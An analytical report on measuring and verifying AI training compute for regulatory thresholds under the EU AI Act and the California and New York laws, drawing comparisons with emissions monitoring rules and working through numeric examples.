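A coal plant's gas leaves through one or a few stacks that an inspector can visit, but a training run can move between data centres. Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model in one data centre and 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning in another. It also pays a third company to generate private training text, using 1.0 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but no site's meter shows more than 8.0 × 10^24. The sites may also be beyond the regulator's reach, since Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

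A compute meter therefore has to keep track of the model as well as the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that secure processors combine records from many chips into one claim about a model, such as that training it took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. A stack monitor doesn't have to trace emissions to customers, because the carbon market charges the plant for each tonne, whichever customer used the electricity.

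A regulator can add up the tonnes from several stacks, but adding up the compute totals of several models can count the same operations twice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that the developer builds into it. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and trains each copy with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each new model has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two totals add up to 2.2 × 10^25, although the chips executed only 1.3 × 10^25.

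Experts disagree about how to add up the compute of combined models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule gives a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25, because they doubt that combining models necessarily creates new capabilities. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. An emissions regulator would require a plant with ten boilers to report the emissions of all ten, not just those of the largest.

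### Which operations count

A tonne of carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, whereas reportable compute also depends on what the operations were for. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the 10^25 threshold, this includes:

- training that updates the model's parameters
- generating synthetic data that is not public, including any the developer discards
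- the earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as a starting point

Providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation
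- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers
- recomputing activations to save memory

The Commission says this list may change as the technology develops. For models without systemic risk, it also uses a narrower total that includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The same operations can therefore count for one purpose but not another under the same guidelines.

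The table shows what a perfect meter might record during the development of one model, if the developer did all the work on its own chips.

| Activity | Operations executed | Reportable for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Recomputing activations | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Generating private synthetic text | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Failed experiments | 4.0 × 10^24 | 0 |
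| Training a reward model | 0.5 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The meter's reading is accurate, but it is 81 per cent above the reportable total. A better meter would not close the gap, because a meter does not record what the operations were for. The synthetic text accounts for only 8 per cent of the operations, but including or excluding it determines whether the model is above the threshold.

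If the developer had made that text public, the reportable total would be 9.0 × 10^24, below the threshold, for the same work. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds online, but a developer knows which text it generated itself. As written, the exception gives a company just above the threshold a reason to publish its training text.

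The treatment of discarded text is also awkward. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the experiment fails and the developer discards all 100, none of it counts. Generating the samples takes the same compute in both cases, so the count depends on what the developer does with them afterwards.

Erben and colleagues would usually not count the generation of synthetic text as training compute. They count a computation if it updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this test to Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. In one phase, several models wrote answers to a set of prompts, and another model graded them. A reference copy of Tülu then calculated its probability of giving each selected answer, and the developers used these probabilities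 in training.

Erben and colleagues count the probabilities and the training, which together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. They leave out the answers and grades because another developer could reuse them, just as it could reuse human-written text. They also point out that auditors may be unable to tell which model wrote a text, and that a rule should not favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that make their own.

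These are good practical reasons, but the AI Act's recital names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's rule is closer to that wording, and it prevents a developer from leaving out the compute a large model uses to generate most of a smaller model's training text. In the example above, Erben and colleagues' rule would give 9.0 × 10^24 and put the model below the threshold.

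Emissions rules also depend on some distinctions that a meter cannot detect. The EU, for example, rates emissions from biomass as zero. A laboratory can estimate the biomass share by testing for carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that is present in wood but has decayed away in fossil fuels. No similar test can show the purpose of an arithmetic operation, so a regulator has to rely on records of how the developer used the result.

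### Calibrating a compute meter

A tester could check a compute meter by running a reference workload, meaning a program with a known number of operations, just as testers check a stack analyser with gas of known concentration. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations by the standard method, or 1.1 × 10^12 when *n* is 8,192. Running the multiplication 100,000 times on one H100 would take about three minutes at 60 per cent of peak speed. The correct total would be 1.1 × 10^17 operations, so a meter that shows 1.21 × 10^17 reads 10 per cent too high.

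Such a test would immediately reveal if a meter was calculating operations from the chip's top clock speed, which would overstate them by 15 per cent in NVIDIA's A100 example.

A compute meter is in one respect easier to calibrate than a CEMS. A reference workload would test the whole calculation on a chip, from the counters to the final total, whereas a CEMS has no reference standard for its flow reading. The workload's correct total can also be worked out by arithmetic, while the value on a calibration gas cylinder's label is itself uncertain.

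The tester would still have to specify the test's method, because software can pad a matrix to a more convenient size or skip multiplications by zero, and both change the number of operations executed. The tester would also have to specify the number format and repeat the test for each format the developer uses. Matrix multiplication keeps a chip much busier than real training does, because training pauses for data and communication, so a short training run of a small published model would be a useful second test.

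*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes similar rules for a system that measures how much computing capacity different machines can supply. Its baseline is a public specification instead of a particular chip, so the scale would still work when the hardware changes. It also calls for unpredictable spot checks and enough disclosure for outsiders to recompute the results. The system measures available capacity, not operations executed, but a regulator could use the same rules for a compute meter. The spot checks need to be unpredictable because a developer that knew the time of a test could make the meter accurate only during the test. Disclosure should be easy because a reference workload contains none of the developer's data or model.

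A correct total from one chip doesn't show that the meters cover every chip, or that the developer has classified the operations correctly. Testers could check the classification by running jobs whose purpose they know and counting how many the system labels correctly. Ansari thinks regulators need published error rates before they rely on power monitoring to detect training. He names molecular dynamics and financial modelling among the workloads that power readings alone can't distinguish from training, so the test jobs should include both.

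Even a good test set would not help with synthetic text, because a developer can decide to train on a model's answer weeks after the meter records the operations that produced it.

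## When to require calculation, measurement or both

American rules lead most coal plants to measure carbon dioxide in the stack, while European rules let most operators choose between measuring and calculating it. This difference is only partly due to accuracy. It also depends on which other gases a plant has to monitor and how much a second check costs. For training compute, regulators have so far left the choice of method almost entirely to developers.

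### Why American coal plants use stack monitors

The American monitoring rule, Part 75, belongs to the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The rule also covers carbon dioxide, according to *Purpose and scope* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. eCFR's *General operating requirements*, in the June 2026 text, gives operators three ways to determine carbon dioxide emissions: using a flow monitor with a carbon dioxide analyser, using a flow monitor with an oxygen analyser, or calculating emissions from the measured carbon content of the fuel.

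These options apply to all fuels, so a coal plant could in principle calculate its carbon dioxide emissions. But it normally needs a flow monitor anyway to measure sulphur dioxide, and an oxygen or carbon dioxide analyser to measure nitrogen oxides. Part 75 lets the operator use the same two instruments for carbon dioxide, so measuring it costs little extra.

Gas- and oil-fired plants can avoid much of this equipment. J. J. Keller's *Part 75 continuous emission monitoring* lists an optional protocol that lets them estimate sulphur dioxide without a stack monitor. A gas plant that uses it may have no flow monitor, and installing one only for carbon dioxide would be expensive when the plant already meters its gas. So coal and gas plants probably differ in practice more because of sulphur than because of carbon.

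Part 75 also requires an operator with two monitoring systems in one stack to name one as the primary system in its monitoring plan. The operator can report the backup's readings only when the primary system is out of service, so it can't compare the two totals and report the lower one.

### Why the EU asks for a calculation as well

The EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation lets operators calculate or measure most carbon dioxide emissions, and use different methods for different parts of a site. It requires them to measure nitrous oxide emissions from the industrial processes it covers.

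An operator that measures carbon dioxide in the stack must normally also calculate the year's emissions from fuel and materials, to check the measured total. This calculation can be less precise than one the operator submits as its main result. An operator that calculates its emissions doesn't have to install a stack monitor to check them.

This is reasonable because calculation costs less than measurement, as a plant already has the fuel bills and stock records it needs. Suppose the flow monitor at the example coal plant reads 5 per cent high, so that the stack data give 2.48 million tonnes and the fuel data give 2.37 million. The gap is larger than the fuel error of about 1.4 per cent would explain, which justifies checking the flow monitor. A few days of office work could save the operator €5.9 million in allowances.

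### The American reporting programme in late 2026

The United States also has a broader Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers more than 8,000 facilities. In *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 source categories after the 2024 reporting year. It argued that no statute requires it to collect this information outside the oil and gas sector.

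As of early November 2026, the EPA had not adopted the proposal, but it had twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the date from 31 March to 30 October 2026. In October, the EPA (2026) announced a second extension, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 50,000 comments to consider and had not prepared its reporting software in time. Two environmental groups sued over the second extension on 22 October.

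Part 75 is based on the acid-rain provisions of the Clean Air Act, so it will remain in force even if the EPA adopts the proposal, unless the agency changes it separately. Power plants in the Acid Rain Program would still have to report their carbon dioxide, while most other industries would no longer report theirs to the federal government.

### The Commission's 30 per cent margin

For training compute, the European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer can estimate compute from GPU time for one phase and from the model's design for another. The Commission expects the developer to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. At the example coal plant, an error of 30 per cent would be about 710,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth €35 million.

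The margin leaves a wide band around the threshold where a report cannot settle the model's status. If a developer reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The limits of this band are:

10^25 ÷ 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24

10^25 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 × 10^25

However, the Commission tells developers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold. A developer that estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP therefore only has to keep monitoring its compute, although it may already have exceeded the threshold.

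The Commission would also find it hard to show that a developer had exceeded the margin, because it would need a better estimate of its own. It can request information from developers, and its *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, computational resources and energy consumption among what they must document. Officials could calculate 6ND from the architecture and token count, then compare the result with the energy used. This check would be circular if the developer had calculated its energy use from its compute estimate instead of metering it.

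The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In May 2026, their download page still offered only the July 2025 version. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

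A developer that should have notified the Commission but didn't can face a fine, and the Commission can classify its model as having systemic risk anyway. A developer near the threshold is therefore safer notifying than relying on the lower of two estimates. It can still argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

In its guidelines, the Commission also uses training compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company therefore needs the ratio of the two figures, and an error that changes both by the same proportion will cancel out.

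If the company fine-tunes all of the model's parameters, it can use 6ND for both figures:

(6 × N × new tokens) ÷ (6 × N × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the company crosses the threshold when it trains on more than 5 trillion. It doesn't need the parameter count or any chip records. If the original developer also used reinforcement learning, the true compute ratio will be lower than the token ratio, so the shortcut is conservative.

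Using different methods for the two figures can give the wrong answer. Suppose the modification takes 30 per cent of the original compute, but the company overstates the modification's compute by 20 per cent because it assumes too high a utilisation. If it divides this by a correct 6ND figure for the original, it gets 36 per cent and wrongly concludes that it has become a provider.

### California and New York

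Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prescribes a method for counting operations or a margin of error. If one method gives 9 × 10^25 and another gives 1.1 × 10^26, the definitions do not determine which figure the developer must use. The developer need not publish either figure, so outsiders may never learn that the two differed.

Because both laws also count integer operations, a developer that uses chip counters would have to check that they cover integer calculations.

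The states could fix much of this without choosing a method. They could require developers whose estimates are within a factor of two of 10^26 to file the estimate, the method and the phases it covers. New York could do this through its disclosure statements. California's Department of Technology could recommend the same requirement in its first review of the definition, due by 1 January 2027.

### How much accuracy the thresholds need

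Heim and Koessler's argument that the exact method is not critical rests on the rapid growth of training runs. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, an error can be converted into a delay:

delay in months = 12 × ln(error factor) ÷ ln(4)

Understating compute by a factor of 1.3 makes the largest runs appear to cross a threshold 2.3 months late. A factor of two makes the delay six months, and a factor of ten makes it 20 months. A delay of two months is tolerable if the regulator mainly wants to know which companies are at the frontier, but a delay of 20 months would exempt several generations of models.

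Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. An error of 30 per cent would then matter only for models near the bottom of the list. They also warn that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because developers now improve models with synthetic data and extra computation when a model answers a question. A more exact count would therefore improve legal certainty more than safety.

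Legal certainty and fairness to competitors still matter for a company near the threshold. If two companies train identical models and only the one with better records has to notify the Commission, the rule discourages good record-keeping. A regulator can avoid this by requiring more accuracy near the threshold than elsewhere.

### Testing the tenfold flag

Erben and colleagues, who want developers to report both estimates, give a factor of more than ten as their example of an implausible gap. Suppose a developer reports 3.0 × 10^24 from the model's design and 2.5 × 10^25 from GPU time. The ratio is 8.3, so it would not trigger the flag. The geometric mean, which they propose to compare with the threshold, is:

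√(3.0 × 10^24 × 2.5 × 10^25) = 8.7 × 10^24

The model would escape both the threshold and any questions, although one estimate puts it at two and a half times the limit.

The Commission's own margin implies a much stricter test. If both estimates are accurate to within 30 per cent, the true total is at most 1.3 times the lower estimate and at least 0.7 times the higher one. Both can be true only if:

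higher estimate ÷ lower estimate ≤ 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.86

When the ratio is above 1.86, at least one of the estimates must therefore be outside the margin, so the regulator has good reason to ask for an explanation. This rule would also flag some honest developers. In the comparison of 23 models, the average ratio was 1.4 and at least one model's ratio was probably above 2. But the regulator would only be asking for records, and it can skip the request when both estimates are far above or far below every relevant threshold.

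A small ratio doesn't prove that either estimate is right, because the comparison may be circular. The regulator should therefore ask where the utilisation figure came from before it gives any weight to the agreement.

### Cloud companies' records

A cloud company can provide figures that do not depend on the developer's reporting. Erben and colleagues note that such companies could verify a customer's usage without access to proprietary information. The companies' records can serve the same purpose as coal suppliers' invoices in emissions reporting.

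Suppose a developer declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cloud company's records show that it rented 12,000 H100s for 50 days. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips could execute:

12,000 × 4.32 million seconds × 989 trillion = 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The declared total implies utilisation of only 17.6 per cent, below the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, the run would be just above the European threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as using the hardware to serve customers for a third of the time, but should have job logs to support it.

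The regulator could ask the cloud company only for the number and type of chips, the rental dates, and whether the developer had exclusive use of the chips. These records would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. They would not cover chips the developer rented elsewhere, so the regulator would also need a signed list of all the developer's suppliers.

### Criteria for choosing a method

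A regulator that needs a figure before training has to accept a calculation, because no operations have taken place yet. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Erben and colleagues similarly propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. Measurements can replace the estimate as the run proceeds.

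After training, one method is enough if its estimate is far enough from the threshold. The table shows which estimates can establish whether a model is above or below the European threshold. The 10 per cent error for 6ND is illustrative and assumes ordinary pre-training. The GPU-time row assumes 35 per cent utilisation, but the true figure could be from 20 to 60 per cent.

| Method | Clearly below the threshold if the estimate is under | Clearly above it if the estimate is over |
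|---|---|---|
| 6ND, accurate to 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Any method, accurate to 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.43 × 10^25 |
| GPU time with assumed utilisation | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.75 × 10^25 |

A developer whose compute estimate falls between the two figures in a table row needs a better method or a second one. Developers in this range also have the strongest incentive to understate their compute. A regulator can therefore concentrate its checks on this narrow range, provided that it also looks for large omissions by developers that claim to be far below the threshold.

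Calculation loses its advantage over measurement when the process varies, as it does in reinforcement learning. The developer may change the number and length of the model's answers during the run, so records of what the chips did are more useful there than in pre-training.

A second method is worth the effort only if its inputs differ from those of the first. Tensor counters can therefore check a 6ND estimate, but a GPU-time estimate cannot if its utilisation figure came from 6ND.

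The regulator also has to consider what equipment exists. Coal plants could measure carbon dioxide cheaply because they already had flow monitors, and many developers already have chips with tensor counters. A rule could require developers to save the counters' readings now. Requiring secure, sealed meters would be premature because nobody has built one that is ready for regulatory use.

### A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP

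If a developer trains a model with 33 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 1.98 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the European threshold. No ordinary error in counting the parameters, tokens or attention operations would bring the total up to the threshold, so one calculation is enough.

The number of chips provides a check that takes almost no effort. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take 1,000 H100s about 59 days. Even at full speed, those chips could execute only 5.0 × 10^24 operations in that time with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, they would need 99 per cent utilisation to reach the threshold, which is not realistic.

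Leaving compute out of the total is a greater risk than counting it inaccurately. If a developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP itself but started from existing weights that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the reportable total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead paid another company to generate private training text with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's chip records would not show the compute used for the existing weights or the generated text.

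A regulator should ask the developer whether it built on existing weights, used private synthetic text or trained mainly on very long passages. If it did none of these, a second estimate would add work without changing the result. If it did any of them, the developer should calculate that part separately and add it to the total.

### A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with heavy reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, with 6.0 × 10^24 from pre-training and 3.0 × 10^24 from reinforcement learning. The case for requiring both calculation and measurement is clearest here, because the total is only 10 per cent below the European threshold and a third of it comes from reinforcement learning, the phase that is hardest to calculate.

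The developer may have counted only the training step of reinforcement learning, at 6 operations per parameter for each token. If it trained on half of the text that the model generated, each token it kept also took 4 operations to generate. The correct factor is then 10 instead of 6:

3.0 × 10^24 × 10 ÷ 6 = 5.0 × 10^24

The total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The chip counters can test this without relying on any of those factors. Suppose the reinforcement learning ran on 8,000 H100s for 60 days, with tensor activity of 13.5 per cent and a clock at 90 per cent of the speed used to calculate the official peak:

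8,000 × 5.18 million seconds × 989 trillion × 0.135 × 0.90 = 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with the corrected calculation.

The metered figure may include work that need not count, such as evaluations or recomputed activations. To bring the total down to the threshold, the developer would have to show from its logs that such work took at least 1.0 × 10^24 operations, or a fifth of the metered figure. If it can't, the regulator should treat the model as above the threshold. Averaging the two totals would give about 1.0 × 10^25, which would not settle whether the model is above the threshold.

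The developer should also say in advance which figure it will use for each phase, as Part 75 requires a plant to name its primary monitor. Otherwise it could run both methods and report the lower result.

Metering also shows when the notification is due. If the reinforcement learning proceeds at a steady rate, it uses about 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The total reaches 10^25 FLOP on day 48, and the developer then has two weeks, until day 62, to notify the Commission. If the developer could tell earlier that the total would reach 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then.

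### A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the developer's own chips

A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is five times the European threshold, so one documented calculation is enough in Europe. The classification would be wrong only if the developer had overstated its compute by a factor of five, and it has little reason to do so because overstating would subject it to duties it could otherwise avoid.

California and New York need more evidence because the same figure is half of their 10^26 threshold, so an omitted phase as large as everything the developer counted would bring the total to the threshold. An omission that large is now plausible because some developers may use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The developer should therefore list every phase and support the total with an independent record.

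There are no rental bills for the developer's own chips, but an electricity company normally meters the supply to its data centre. With the middle assumptions used earlier for H100s (60 per cent of the electricity reaches the GPUs, which execute 6.6 × 10^11 operations per joule), the run should need:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (0.60 × 6.6 × 10^11) = 1.26 × 10^14 joules, or about 35,000 megawatt-hours

This is an average of 16 megawatts over 90 days. That much electricity corresponds to 2.8 × 10^25 operations of training compute under the low assumptions and 7.1 × 10^25 under the high ones. If the bills match, the run is probably below the American threshold, although heavy use of 8-bit numbers could make the true total higher.

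If the bills show an average of 40 megawatts, the middle estimate rises to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The bills would not prove a violation, because the other operations may have served customers or trained a different model, but they would justify asking for the job logs and the chip maker's sales records. If the developer had saved its tensor activity, it could probably answer the question much faster.

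Requiring sealed meters for this run would be excessive. The developer already has to follow the European rules, and if its next model is four times larger, the total will be 2 × 10^26 operations and the exact count will matter much less.

### An international limit on training runs

An international treaty that capped training runs would need stronger evidence than a domestic notification rule, because a government that wanted to hide a run could order its companies to falsify their records. The inspected side would supply the parameter counts, the token counts and the readings from ordinary chip counters. A treaty should therefore require a calculated declaration before each large run, followed by measurement with equipment that both sides trust.

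The treaty should count executed operations instead of reportable ones, because a meter cannot measure what an operation was for. Under a limit of 10^26 executed operations, a developer that recomputed all its activations could use only 7.5 × 10^25 for the training itself. That is a drawback, but it means inspectors don't have to accept a government's claim that a quarter of the operations didn't count.

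Meters on declared chips would not reveal a hidden data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 16,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 180 days. They would draw about 16 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Inspectors would therefore need chip sales records and a way to find unexplained electricity use, as well as readings from every declared site.

Until secure meters exist, the parties could limit the electricity for each run. Under the high assumptions, 70 per cent of the electricity reaches the GPUs, which execute 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, so 10^26 operations take about 50,000 megawatt-hours. If using 8-bit numbers doubles the operations per joule, the safe limit falls to about 25,000 megawatt-hours. Many legitimate runs of well under 10^26 operations would exceed that limit, and the parties would have to lower it further whenever more efficient chips came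 into use.
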